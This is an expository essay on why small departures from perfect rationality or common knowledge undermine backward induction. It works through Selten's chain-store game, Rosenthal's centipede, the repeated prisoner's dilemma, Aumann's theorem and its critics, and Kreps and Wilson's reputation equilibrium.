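# How small departures from exact rationality overturn backward induction

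## Three finite games and the argument from the last move

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and the payoffs from every combination of moves. A strategy is a complete plan for one player, with a choice for every situation that could arise in the game, including those that never do. Many games have a last move that everyone can foresee, and backward induction is an old method for solving them. One finds the best choice at the last move, then the best choice at the move before it given that last choice, and so on back to the start.

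Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, traces the general procedure to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book of 1944 and describes it as a way of making a game smaller. The analyst starts with a decision after which the game ends, whatever is chosen, and selects the action with the highest payoff for the player who decides there. The analyst then replaces that decision with the payoffs the action leads to, and repeats the process on the smaller game. When only one set of payoffs is left, the selected actions together make up the solution.

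Hardly anyone objects to backward induction in short games, but in some long ones it gives answers that even game theorists have trouble believing as forecasts. The three standard examples are the chain-store game, the centipede game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each, at least one player seems able to make a large gain, but reasoning backward from the last move rules it out.

### The chain store

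The first game comes from the German economist Reinhard Selten. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a working paper that reached print in 1978, imagined a chain store with one branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor. The 20 competitors decide in a fixed order, one at a time, whether to open a rival shop. When a competitor enters, the store either accommodates it and shares the market, or fights it with a price war. Everyone sees all earlier decisions, nobody can strike a deal, and the store cares about its total over the 20 towns. The payoffs in each town are these:

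| What happens in the town | Entrant gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Entrant enters, store accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

*The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) relates the game to a long dispute among economists and lawyers over predatory pricing, which means cutting prices to ruinous levels to drive out one rival or scare off the next. Selten himself warned readers not to take the story as a model of a real situation, since it was a convenient way to describe a piece of mathematics.

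Suppose first that there is only one town. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The one-town game has two equilibria in which nobody randomizes. In the first, the entrant enters and the store accommodates. The entrant's payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if it stayed out, and the store's would drop from 2 to 0 if it fought. In the second, the store plans to fight and the entrant stays out. The entrant's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it entered. The store already gets 5, its highest possible payoff, and Kreps and Wilson (1982) point out in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that planning to fight does not lower the store's payoff as long as the entrant stays out.

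The second equilibrium looks doubtful because it depends on a threat that the store would not want to carry out. Once an entrant has come in, the store gets 0 from fighting and 2 from accommodating. In 1965 Selten had defined a stricter standard that excludes such threats. A subgame is a part of a game that starts from some point the players can recognize and runs to the end. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those never reached. "Enter, accommodate" meets this standard, but "Stay out, fight" fails in the subgame that begins just after entry. Kamiński notes that in finite games where players move one at a time and see everything that came before, the subgame-perfect equilibria are exactly the solutions that backward induction finds.

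With the other 19 towns restored, fighting in town 1 intuitively seems worthwhile, because it could scare off the 19 later competitors. The store loses 2 by fighting but gains 3 (5 instead of 2) for each competitor it scares away, so a single deterred competitor more than makes up for one fight.

The induction starts in town 20. No competitor comes later, so the store will accommodate entry there, whatever it did before. Entrant 20 can work this out and enters. In town 19 the store might want to fight as a warning to entrant 20. But entrant 20 will enter regardless, so fighting would lower the store's payoff by 2 and deter no one. The store therefore accommodates, and entrant 19, foreseeing this, enters. The same reasoning applies to town 18 and to each earlier town, back to town 1. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the store accommodates every time. It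 would accommodate after any history, even one in which it had fought ten times in a row. The store's total payoff is 40, compared with 100 if every competitor had stayed out.

The argument depends on the claim that fighting deters nobody, and that claim depends on what the players know about one another. Entrant 20 needs to know only that the store will take 2 over 0. Entrant 19 needs to know that the store knows that entrant 20 knows this. For entrant 18 the chain is two links longer, and by town 1 it has dozens of links. Theorists usually cover all of them by assuming common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the chain-store game both the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, so the store cannot make anyone believe that it is a predator, "since they know he is not," as Trockel writes.

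### The centipede

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, presented a second game, which later writers named the centipede after its diagram. Two players take turns at ten decision points, or nodes, and at each one the player whose turn it is either stops the game or moves on. Both payoffs start at 0. Moving on lowers the mover's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so each time both players move on once, both end up 2 better off.

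| Node | Who decides | Payoffs if that player stops (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | −1, 3 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 2, 2 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 1, 5 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 4, 4 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 3, 7 |
| 7 | Player 1 | 6, 6 |
| 8 | Player 2 | 5, 9 |
| 9 | Player 1 | 8, 8 |
| 10 | Player 2 | 7, 11 |
| End | Nobody | 10, 10 |

At node 10, player 2 gets 11 by stopping and 10 by moving on, so player 2 stops. At node 9, player 1 gets 8 by stopping and 7 by moving on, because player 2 would then stop, so player 1 stops. At node 8, player 2 likewise chooses 9 over 8. Stopping is better by 1 at every node back to the first, where player 1 gets 0 by stopping and −1 by moving on. The game therefore ends on the first move with 0 for each player, although each would have received 10 if they had moved on at all ten nodes.

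A player at any of the first nine nodes who moves on and then stops at the next chance loses 1 if the other player stops in between and gains 2 if the other player moves on. So moving on is worthwhile if the other player is more than one-third likely to do the same. The induction reaches its result by setting that likelihood to exactly zero at every node.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T = 5, and the cooperator gets S = 0. Two cooperators get R = 3 each, and two defectors get P = 1 each. In a single round, defection is better whatever the other player does, because it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

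The two players now play N rounds. Both know N (the horizon) and see each round's result before the next begins. Because the two choices within a round are simultaneous, the induction goes back round by round instead of move by move. No rounds follow round N, so both defect in it. In round N − 1, each player knows that the other will defect in round N whatever happens now. Cooperation cannot earn a reward and defection cannot bring on a punishment, so both defect again, and so on back to round 1. This spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones is called unravelling. Over ten rounds it leaves each player with 10 points, against 30 for steady cooperation. Longer games unravel in the same way, so over a thousand rounds the totals are 1,000 and 3,000.

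### What Nash equilibrium rules out by itself

The three games differ in how much theory it takes to get the stark prediction, and this affects what a critic of that prediction has to give up. Even so, writers often treat the games as versions of a single puzzle.

In the chain-store game, deterrence is a Nash equilibrium. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the simplest case, in which the store always fights and competitors never enter. The store collects 100 and could not do better; each competitor gets 1 and would get 0 by entering. If the store instead plans to fight in the first 17 towns and accommodate in the last three, and competitors enter only the last three, the store gets 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91, and again nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Ruling out these equilibria, so that competitors enter every town, requires subgame perfection,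 the further condition that threats make sense when the time comes to carry them out.

The argument for the prisoner's dilemma needs no such requirement. If a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game allowed any cooperation, there would be a last round in which a player might cooperate. That player could defect in that round and every later one instead. The switch would gain at least 1 immediately and lose nothing afterwards, because both players were already going to defect in the later rounds, for 1 point a round, and a player who defects never gets less than 1. Since the player would do better by switching, the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium. Rasmusen uses a version of this argument to show that in every Nash equilibrium both players defect in every round that they actually play. Equilibria can differ only in plans for events that do not happen. One of Rasmusen's examples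 is a player who defects until the other has cooperated ten times, and cooperates from then on. Against an opponent who never cooperates, this player always defects.

The centipede behaves in the same way. If the last node at which a player might move on is node 10, player 2 gets 10 by moving on instead of 11 by stopping. If it is an earlier node, the other player stops next, and the player who moved on gets 1 less than by stopping. Stopping would have been better in both cases, so no such node can exist, and player 1 stops at once in every Nash equilibrium, as Rosenthal observed.

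The chain store game differs from the other two because the store can threaten an entrant with a worse outcome than the one backward induction predicts. An entrant gets 2 in the subgame-perfect equilibrium but 0 if the store fights. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst one player can do to the other is defect, and a player who also defects still gets 1, the equilibrium payoff. In the centipede game, the harshest available move is to stop, which is also the backward-induction move.

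So someone who believes in deterrence can accept Nash equilibrium and dispute only subgame perfection, for instance by doubting that a store that has just fought seven times is still certain to accommodate. But someone who believes that sensible people would cooperate for most of a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma must conclude either that the players are not in a Nash equilibrium or that they are playing a different game from the one described, with other payoffs or less certainty about each other.

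Even so, defection is not the best reply to every strategy. Suppose the opponent in a ten-round game follows the grim strategy, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. Defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Constant defection is the right choice only for a player who is sure enough that the opponent will not play this way.

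### Why Selten called it a paradox

The chain-store game is mathematically consistent. Selten accepted the induction and used the word "paradox" for the conflict between its clear result and how well-informed players could plausibly be expected to act. He still expected deterrence to work because, as Dilmé and Kolb (2025) report in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, he thought competitors who had watched the store fight several times would adjust their behaviour, which they do not do in equilibrium.

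Trockel considers a case in which the first seven competitors trust the induction, enter, and meet seven price wars. By the same reasoning, the eighth should enter too. But if the eighth and the next eight stay out, the store collects 9 × 5 = 45 from those towns, already more than the 40 it would have made by accommodating everyone. Fighting would then have been profitable, and the eighth competitor would have been right to stay out. The first seven would also have done better to stay out, as a believer in deterrence would expect them to do from the beginning.

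Selten thought this harder to explain away than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where one can suppose that players develop secondary utilities as they play. These are motives beyond the stated payoffs, such as a reluctance to betray a partner who has been cooperating. He found a similar explanation less satisfactory for the chain store. That seems right, since the store fights for profit, which is already included in the payoffs.

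Selten's own answer was that people do not decide in the way game theory assumes. He proposed three levels of decision making. At the level of routine, a person does what worked before in similar situations, judging similarity by crude criteria. At the level of imagination, the person pictures how each option might influence the course of events. At the level of reasoning, the person consciously analyses the situation, using simplified models whose assumptions come from imagination. Game theory allows only for this third level. In Selten's account, the levels can produce different decisions about the same problem, and routine determines how many levels to use and which result to act on. A store manager could therefore accept the induction as sound and still fight the first entrant.

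This is a believable explanation of how people can understand the argument without acting on it. It is much less useful for forecasting, because it gives no formula for when deterrence should begin to fail or how that depends on the payoffs and the number of towns. Selten did not regard the theory of ideally rational players as refuted. Moldovanu and Ockenfels (2016), in *The ideas of Reinhard Selten*, recall that he called himself a "methodological dualist", meaning that he worked separately on the theory of fully rational play and the theory of actual behaviour.

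### Games without a known last move

All three arguments need a last move that everyone can identify, and without one the results change. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a constant probability c of another round, and that both players use the grim strategy. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − c) on average and defecting now is worth 5 + c/(1 − c), so cooperation is at least as good whenever c is 1/2 or more, and the resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect. A similar result holds for the chain store. If competitors stay out until the store first accommodates someone and enter ever after, fighting is the store's best reply to an entry whenever the chance of a further town is at least 2/5. These results depend on a steady chance of continuing, not just on uncertainty about the end date. Rasmusen distinguishes a game that will end at some unknown time before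 a fixed date, which still behaves like a finite game, from one with a constant chance of ending, which looks the same however long it has lasted. Without the induction, however, the theory predicts much less. The folk theorem shows that if players are patient enough and the game is likely enough to go on, almost any pattern of behaviour, including permanent defection, can occur in some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

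This leaves an awkward jump between the predictions for a very long game and an endless one. Rosenthal thought that a real firm would act much the same early in either, and most attempts to deal with the three games try to accommodate that judgement. A stricter school holds that common knowledge of rationality implies the induction, so anyone who plays otherwise lacks either the rationality or the knowledge. Kreps and Wilson keep the players rational but let the competitors assign a small probability to the store being a type that likes to fight. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can similarly suspect that their opponent reciprocates. Rosenthal preferred to let players expect errors from one another, and a related approach has them settle for strategies that are almost the best available. Critics of all these repairs object that a theorist who is free to choose the small change can get nearly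 any outcome. Argument alone has not decided between these positions, and researchers have turned to experiments, first with people and recently with language models.

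## The case that backward induction follows from common knowledge of rationality

Aumann's *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995) supports the strict school by proving that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play follows the backward-induction path. In such a game, the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The theorem therefore applies to the chain store and centipede games but not to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players choose simultaneously.

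### Rationality at every node

Apt and Simon (2022) give the exact definitions that the theorem depends on, along with its proof, in *A Tutorial for Computer Scientists on Finite Extensive Games with Perfect Information*. The model starts from a set of possible states. Each state specifies a full strategy for every player, including what they would do at nodes that play never reaches. A player knows something if it is true in every state that the player cannot distinguish from the actual one, so anything a player knows is true. Players always know their own strategies.

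Aumann calls a player substantively rational if, at each of the player's own nodes, there is no other strategy that the player knows would give a higher payoff from that node onwards. This condition is weak in that it allows even a wild gamble unless the player knows that another option would turn out better, but it is demanding in that it applies at every node, including those that the player knows play will never reach.

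A shortened version of Rosenthal's centipede illustrates the proof. It stops after node 3, so moving on there ends the game with payoffs of 1 for player 1 and 5 for player 2.

1. At node 3, stopping pays player 1 more than moving on (2 against 1), whatever anyone else does. A rational player 1 therefore has a strategy that stops at node 3, even if the same strategy stops at node 1 and node 3 never comes up.
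2. Player 2 knows that player 1 is rational, and so knows that player 1 would stop at node 3. From node 2, moving on would pay player 2 2 and stopping would pay 3. A rational player 2 has a strategy that stops at node 2.
3. Player 1 knows that player 2 is rational, and also knows that player 2 knows that player 1 is rational. Player 1 can therefore work out step 2. Moving on at node 1 would pay −1 and stopping pays 0, so player 1 stops.

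The argument needs two layers of knowledge about knowledge for three nodes and nine layers for ten. The same induction proves the result for any finite game in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes that the player could still bring about. The premises are also consistent, because a model with a single state, in which everyone follows backward induction and knows it, satisfies all of them.

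### The objection from surprise

The problem starts at step 2, where player 2 is still assumed to trust player 1 to be rational at node 3. Player 2 gets to choose at node 2 only if player 1 has moved on at node 1, and according to the proof, a rational player 1 never does that.

Rosenthal raised this problem in 1981 with a game he called Example 2. Player 1 decides first, then player 2, then player 1 again. In every Nash equilibrium player 1 ends the game immediately, and player 1's best choice at the last node would also be good for player 2. The following numbers are only an illustration, but they have that structure:

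| Node | Who decides | Payoffs if that player stops (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 4, 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 0, 0 |
| End | Nobody | 3, 3 |

By backward induction, player 1 would move on at node 3 to get 3 rather than 0. Player 2 would therefore move on at node 2, and player 1 should stop at node 1, because 4 is better than 3. If player 1 moves on at node 1 anyway, giving up a certain 4 for at most 3, player 2 has to decide whether to ignore this blunder or allow for another at node 3. If player 2 thinks a second blunder is more than two-thirds likely, taking the safe 1 is better. Rosenthal thought it hopeless to say anything sensible about player 2's decision without information that is not in the game tree.

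In the centipede game, the same doubt has the opposite effect. Player 2 gains if player 1 continues a second time, so an odd first move gives player 2 a reason to continue. That first move need not be a mistake, since player 1 has a good reason to make it if they expect it to confuse player 2.

Ken Binmore argued in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies once someone had left the backward-induction path. A departure is evidence about the player who made it, and the others would be foolish to ignore that evidence. About a decade later, Binmore believed this claim was generally accepted, though he was still arguing with Aumann about what happens on the path itself.

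Philip Reny sharpened the objection. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, credits him with showing that the players cannot have common certainty of each other's rationality at the second node of a centipede. If they did, player 2 would stop there, and player 1 would have expected this. But then player 1 knowingly gave up a payoff of 0 for −1, which is not rational. So at node 2, player 2 must have some doubt, either about player 1's rationality or about what player 1 thinks of player 2.

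Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden applied the argument to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989). The induction assumes that the players will still believe in each other's rationality in round N − 1, whatever has happened by then. But a player can destroy that belief by cooperating in round 1. If the opponent defects in that round, the player who cooperates gets 0 points instead of 1. But the opponent may then wonder whether cooperation would be returned. If the opponent tries it even once, a player who defects in that round gets 5 points instead of 1. Cooperating in round 1 is therefore justified if the chance of this is better than one in four. Pettit and Sugden concluded that a shared belief in rationality at the outset does not commit the players to defecting throughout, because they might lose that belief after the moves that the induction has to consider.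 They did not conclude that rational players must cooperate.

### Aumann's answer

Aumann thinks the argument from surprise is unsound. The theorem applies to states in which rationality is common knowledge when play begins. In those states player 1 stops at node 1, so there is no surprise to interpret. If player 1 moves on instead, the premises were false and the theorem does not apply.

This is a fair reading of the theorem, but step 2 still relies on what player 2 would do at a node that play does not reach. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) shows that the centipede result does not need this reliance. It replaces substantive rationality with material rationality, which applies only at nodes that play reaches. Suppose that, across all states in which material rationality is common knowledge, the latest node play reaches is node 6, where player 2 decides. Player 2 must stop there, since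 play would otherwise reach node 7. Player 1 knew this at node 5 but still moved on, getting 3 when stopping would have given 4. Player 1 therefore knowingly made the worse choice at a node that play reached, which contradicts material rationality. The same argument rules out every other latest node except node 1.

The proof works only if the players judge their options by what they know when they reach a node. Aumann gives a three-node example in which both players can move on despite common knowledge of a weaker kind of rationality, based on what they know before the game. Player 2 cannot tell in advance which of two strategies player 1 has. One is to move on at node 1 and stop at node 3. The other is to stop at node 1 but move on at node 3 if play gets there. Moving on at node 2 would be right against the second strategy, so player 2 does not know before the game that it is a mistake.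 Once play reaches node 2, player 2 can rule out the second strategy and so knows that moving on is a mistake.

Material rationality is not enough in every game of perfect information, so the dispute about unreached nodes remains in the games where it falls short. Aumann also warns that the theorem requires absolute knowledge and that belief with probability 1 is no substitute. This difference determines whether surprises are possible. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, define a surprise as an event that a player was certain would not happen but did not know would not happen. On that definition, a player whose beliefs all amount to knowledge can never be surprised.

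### What player 2 would believe at node 2

At a conference in 1998, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it does not. In the abstract of a talk, *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern explains that both were right. They seemed to be using the same definitions but differed over the counterfactual "if player 2 were to reach node 2, player 2 would be rational there."

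Halpern made the difference explicit by adding a rule to the model. For any state and node, the rule selects the nearest state in which play reaches that node, and rationality at the node depends on what the player believes in that nearest state. Aumann's result requires the assumption that reaching the node gives players no new doubts about how the others would play from there on, whereas Stalnaker allows such doubts.

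The game in the table above shows how much this matters if player 1's payoff from stopping at node 1 is lowered from 4 to 2. Under backward induction, the players now move on at all three nodes and get 3 each. Suppose instead that player 1 stops at node 1 because player 2 would stop at node 2. Player 2 would stop because, after seeing player 1 move on, they would conclude that player 1 makes senseless choices and would probably choose 0 over 3 at node 3, although player 1 would in fact choose 3. Both players are rational at every node, given what they would believe there, and all of this can be common knowledge, yet they get 2 each instead of 3.

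On Aumann's reading, this cannot happen. Player 2 knows that player 1 would choose 3 at node 3, and still knows it when imagining that play has reached node 2. Stalnaker considers this a substantial assumption about how people change their minds. Player 2 was sure that player 1 would stop at node 1 and that player 1 would choose sensibly at node 3. When the first belief turns out to be false, logic alone does not require player 2 to keep the second.

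Stalnaker seems right that the assumption needs a defence. But his scenario is itself odd, because the move that convinces player 2 that player 1 is irrational is the one backward induction recommends.

### Certainty at the start of the game only

Elchanan Ben-Porath asked what follows if the players begin with common certainty of rationality and nothing restricts their beliefs after a surprise. Certainty here is belief with probability 1, which can turn out to be wrong. His example is a four-node centipede, for which Rosenthal's game cut off after node 4 will do. Moving on at node 4 then ends the game with 4 for each player. Suppose that player 1 has just moved on at node 1. Ben-Porath offers player 2 three theories:

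1. Player 1 is irrational and tosses a coin at each node.
2. Player 1 is rational but thinks that player 2 tosses coins.
3. Player 1 is rational and thinks that player 2 is too, but expects player 2 to adopt the coin-tossing theory of player 1.

Under the first theory, moving on at node 2 gives player 2 an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 3 for stopping. Under the second, moving on gives player 2 5, because player 1 will move on again at node 3. Stopping is better only under the third theory, in which player 1 intends to stop at node 3. Ben-Porath does not think player 2 has clear grounds for preferring any one of these theories. If player 2 might adopt the first, player 1 has a reason to move on at node 1.

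His theorem identifies all the outcomes compatible with common certainty of rationality at the start. One first deletes every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Then one repeatedly deletes every strategy that is always worse than some alternative, which may be a random mixture of other strategies. In the four-node game, this rules out only the two outcomes beyond node 3. In Rosenthal's ten-node game, it also rules out only the last two, so play can continue to node 9 and pay each player 8. Fighting in the chain-store game is also possible.

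So many outcomes survive because player 2 can begin certain that player 1 will stop at once. If player 1 does stop, player 2's plans make no difference, so any of them is a best reply. If player 1 continues instead, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what player 2 should then believe, because it cannot update on an event that had probability zero. The players can therefore begin with common certainty of rationality and lose it during the game. Ben-Porath notes that the same set of outcomes appears when each player is slightly uncertain about the others' payoffs, a case that Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg analysed in 1990.

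Aumann's and Ben-Porath's results are compatible, although Asheim (1999) describes their conclusions as opposite. Aumann assumes true knowledge and rationality at every node, whereas Ben-Porath assumes a belief that may be false and that a surprised player can abandon.

### Looking for a rational explanation

Ben-Porath's players may seem too quick to stop believing in each other's rationality. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi's *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (2002) restricts what players can believe after a surprise. A player strongly believes something if the player is certain of it at the start and stays certain as long as events are logically compatible with it. A player who strongly believes that an opponent is rational therefore looks for a rational explanation of an odd move, and stops believing in the opponent's rationality only when none exists.

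In the three-node centipede, player 1 could rationally move on at node 1, expecting player 2 to move on as well and planning to stop at node 3 for a payoff of 2. Player 2, who strongly believes that player 1 is rational, therefore concludes that player 1 will stop at node 3, and stops at node 2. Player 1 foresees this and stops at node 1. Strong belief also resolves the example in which stopping at node 1 gave a payoff of 2. Player 1 could rationally move on there in the hope of getting 3, so player 2 has no reason to expect an irrational choice at node 3. When each player strongly believes in the other's rationality, in the other's strong belief in rationality, and so on, games without ties end at the backward-induction outcome. The players' plans for unreached nodes may still differ from backward induction.

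A different restriction requires players to expect rational choices from now on but lets them believe anything about past moves. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) builds on this idea, which it credits to Andrés Perea and others. It also points out that players cannot literally hold a common belief in rationality at every point of a game. Step 2 of Aumann's proof needs only the expectation of rational choices in the future, because player 2 relies on player 1's rationality at node 3, not at node 1.

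Both restrictions recover the prediction by adding an assumption about how people interpret surprises, and neither assumption is part of rationality. Under strong belief, player 2 must prefer any rational explanation of player 1's moves, however contrived, to the explanation that player 1 made a mistake. Under belief in future rationality, player 2 must treat even a long run of odd moves as irrelevant to predicting the next one. A reasonable person could make either assumption in some situations and neither in others.

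### How a small failure of mutual knowledge spreads

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. Aumann argued in *Irrationality in Game Theory* (1992), three years before the theorem, that a small failure of mutual knowledge can have large effects on play. The four-node centipede is long enough to show how. Suppose there are three possible states, A, B and C. Player 1 cannot tell A from B, and a rational player 2 cannot tell B from C.

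| State | Probability | Player 2 | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/19 | Always moves on | Both move on throughout | 4, 4 |
| B | 6/19 | Rational | Player 2 stops at node 4 | 1, 5 |
| C | 9/19 | Rational | Player 1 stops at node 3 | 2, 2 |

In states A and B, player 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that player 2 always moves on. Player 1 therefore expects 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 from moving on at node 3 and 2 from stopping, so player 1 moves on. In states B and C, player 2 thinks there is a 40% chance that the state is B, in which case player 1 will move on at node 3. Player 2 therefore expects 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 from moving on at node 2 and 3 from stopping, so player 2 moves on. In state C, player 1 knows that player 2 is rational and will move on at node 2, so player 1 moves on at node 1, stops at node 3 and gets 2 instead of 0.

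In state C, both players are rational and both know that both are rational, but player 2 does not know that player 1 knows this. This single gap in knowledge is enough to take play from node 1 to node 3.

The irrational player in state A is quite likely here only because the game is short. A game with ten nodes can have nine states linked in the same way, each 1.5 times as likely as the one before. The probability that player 2 is irrational is then about 1.3%, yet player 1 moves on at node 1 in every state, even those where the players' knowledge of each other's rationality first fails after many layers.

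### A valid theorem and a doubtful premise

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the validity of Aumann's proof. Aumann regarded common knowledge of rationality as an ideal condition that people rarely meet, and accepted that without it the backward-induction choice can be irrational. The dispute is over whether the theorem helps to predict play when its premise is only nearly true. Binmore rejects a sharp break between perfect common knowledge of rationality and something very close to it. He thinks a theory should not rely on the perfect case if its answer changes as soon as conditions fall slightly short of it.

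In very short games, the exact theory's error is hard to see. Rosenthal asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and letting a stranger decide. The stranger could give them a million dollars and keep one dollar, or leave both of them with nothing. Most would accept a sure sum of less than a million to avoid the risk, even after Rosenthal assured them that the stranger was very sensible. Someone who only wants to maximize expected money and has a 1% doubt about the stranger should accept anything above $990,000, so the exact theory is off by a harmless 1%. In a long centipede game, one player's doubt gives the other a reason to continue at an earlier turn, which gives the first player a reason to continue at a still earlier one, so the error grows with the length of the game.

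Whether doubt overturns backward induction depends on its kind as well as its size. In a further theorem of Ben-Porath's, the players are certain that everyone is rational, but anyone may slip, with a small probability at every node. Backward induction then holds in full. When player 1 moves on at node 1, player 2 attributes it to a slip and learns nothing about what player 1 will do at node 3. A chance of error large enough to keep a centipede going if it came from one player's stubbornness does not do so if it comes from unrelated slips. Common knowledge of rationality leaves no room for players to suspect each other of irrationality. Without it, a prediction of play has to specify what they suspect and what they would conclude from an unexpected move.

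## How a small chance of a tough type deters entry in the chain-store game

Kreps and Wilson change only what the competitors in Selten's game suspect about the store. Before town 1, every competitor assigns a small probability δ, the dose, to the store being tough, meaning that it fights every entry. Otherwise it is an ordinary store with Selten's payoffs. Only the store knows which it is. Kreps and Wilson picture the tough store as a firm that gains from fighting, perhaps because it has unusual costs or an owner who enjoys a fight. Only its behaviour matters to the entrants, so it serves as a behavioural type, a possible kind of player who follows a fixed plan.

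The store's reputation is the probability that entrants currently assign to it being tough, which starts at δ. If nobody enters a town, the entrants learn nothing and the reputation doesn't change. If the store accommodates, its reputation drops to zero permanently, because a tough store never accommodates, and Selten's induction then applies to every remaining town. A fight raises the reputation only if an ordinary store might have accommodated.

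### Working back from town 20

Let p be the store's reputation when it reaches town 20. An ordinary store will accommodate there, since no later entrant is watching, and a tough one will fight. Entrant 20 therefore gets 2 × (1 − p) on average by entering and 1 by staying out, so it stays out if p is above 1/2.

Suppose next that entrant 19 has come in and the store is ordinary. If the store accommodates, it reveals its type and entrant 20 comes in as well, so it earns 2 + 2 = 4. If it fights, it earns 0 now, then 5 if entrant 20 stays out or 2 if not. When the store's reputation is above 1/2, entrant 20 stays out after a fight, so the store fights and earns 5 in total rather than 4.

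When the store's reputation p is below 1/2, an ordinary store can neither always fight nor always accommodate in equilibrium. If ordinary stores always fought, a fight would carry no information and entrant 20 would come in anyway, so an ordinary store would do better to accommodate. If ordinary stores never fought, a fight would prove toughness and keep entrant 20 out, so an ordinary store would do better to fight. The ordinary store must therefore randomize, which it will do only if both choices are worth 4 to it. Because fighting costs the store 2 and keeping an entrant out gains it 3, entrant 20 must stay out with probability 2/3 after a fight. Entrant 20 will randomize only if the store's reputation after a fight is exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, this happens when an ordinary store fights with probability p/(1 − p), which makes the overall chance of a fight, from either kind of store,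 equal to 2p.

Entrant 19 can work all this out. Entering pays if the overall chance of a fight is below 1/2, so entrant 19 comes in if p is below 1/4. Repeating the argument halves the threshold with every town further back. With n towns still to be played, counting the present one, the equilibrium is as follows:

- The entrant stays out if the reputation is above (1/2)ⁿ and enters if it is below. At exactly that level, the entrant stays out with probability 2/3.
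- An ordinary store fights for certain if its reputation is at least (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, except in the last town, where it accommodates.
- If its reputation p is lower than t = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, an ordinary store fights with probability p(1 − t)/((1 − p)t). A fight then lifts its reputation to exactly t.

Kreps and Wilson state these rules for general payoffs, with the letters a and b where Selten's numbers give 3/2 and 1/2.

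### Twenty towns and a dose of one in a thousand

With δ = 0.001 and 20 towns, ten towns are left to play at town 11, counting that one. The entrant's threshold there is 1/1,024, just under δ, so the first 11 entrants stay out. An ordinary store would be certain to fight entry in the first ten towns and would fight with probability 0.51 in town 11, which is still just enough to deter the entrant.

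Entrant 12 enters because the store's reputation is about half the entrant's threshold of 1/512. An ordinary store now fights with probability 0.26. Otherwise it accommodates, and the last eight entrants come in unopposed. The table shows a less likely history, in which an ordinary store keeps fighting and every indifferent entrant happens to stay out.

| Town | Towns left (n) | Reputation on arrival | Entrant | Chance that an ordinary store fights any entry |
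|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20–11 | 0.001 | Stays out | 1 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.001 | Stays out | 0.51 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.001 | Enters | 0.26 |
| 13 | 8 | 1/256 | Indifferent, stays out | 0.50 |
| 14 | 7 | 1/256 | Enters | 0.25 |
| 15 | 6 | 1/64 | Indifferent, stays out | 0.49 |
| 16 | 5 | 1/64 | Enters | 0.24 |
| 17 | 4 | 1/16 | Indifferent, stays out | 0.47 |
| 18 | 3 | 1/16 | Enters | 0.20 |
| 19 | 2 | 1/4 | Indifferent, stays out | 0.33 |
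| 20 | 1 | 1/4 | Enters | 0 |

Only about three in a thousand ordinary stores would fight all four of those entries, so a store that has fought them all reaches town 20 with a reputation of 1/4, up from 1/1,000.

An ordinary store earns 11 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 73 on average, compared with 40 when it is common knowledge that the store is ordinary. Nearly all of the gain comes from imitating a tough type that it almost certainly is not. In the first 11 towns, the store gives up nothing to do this because nobody enters. From town 12 on, it averages 2 per town, the same as it would earn by accommodating, because each fight loses it 2 but gives it a two-thirds chance of gaining 3.

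### Why so little doubt is enough

An entrant comes in only if the overall chance of a fight is 1/2 or less, so by Bayes' rule each fight at least doubles the store's reputation. Nine doublings take the reputation from 0.001 to above 1/2, and after that no entrant comes in. A store that fights every entrant therefore faces at most nine entries, however long the game is. Even if it faces all nine, it earns 11 × 5 = 55 over 20 towns, still more than 40.

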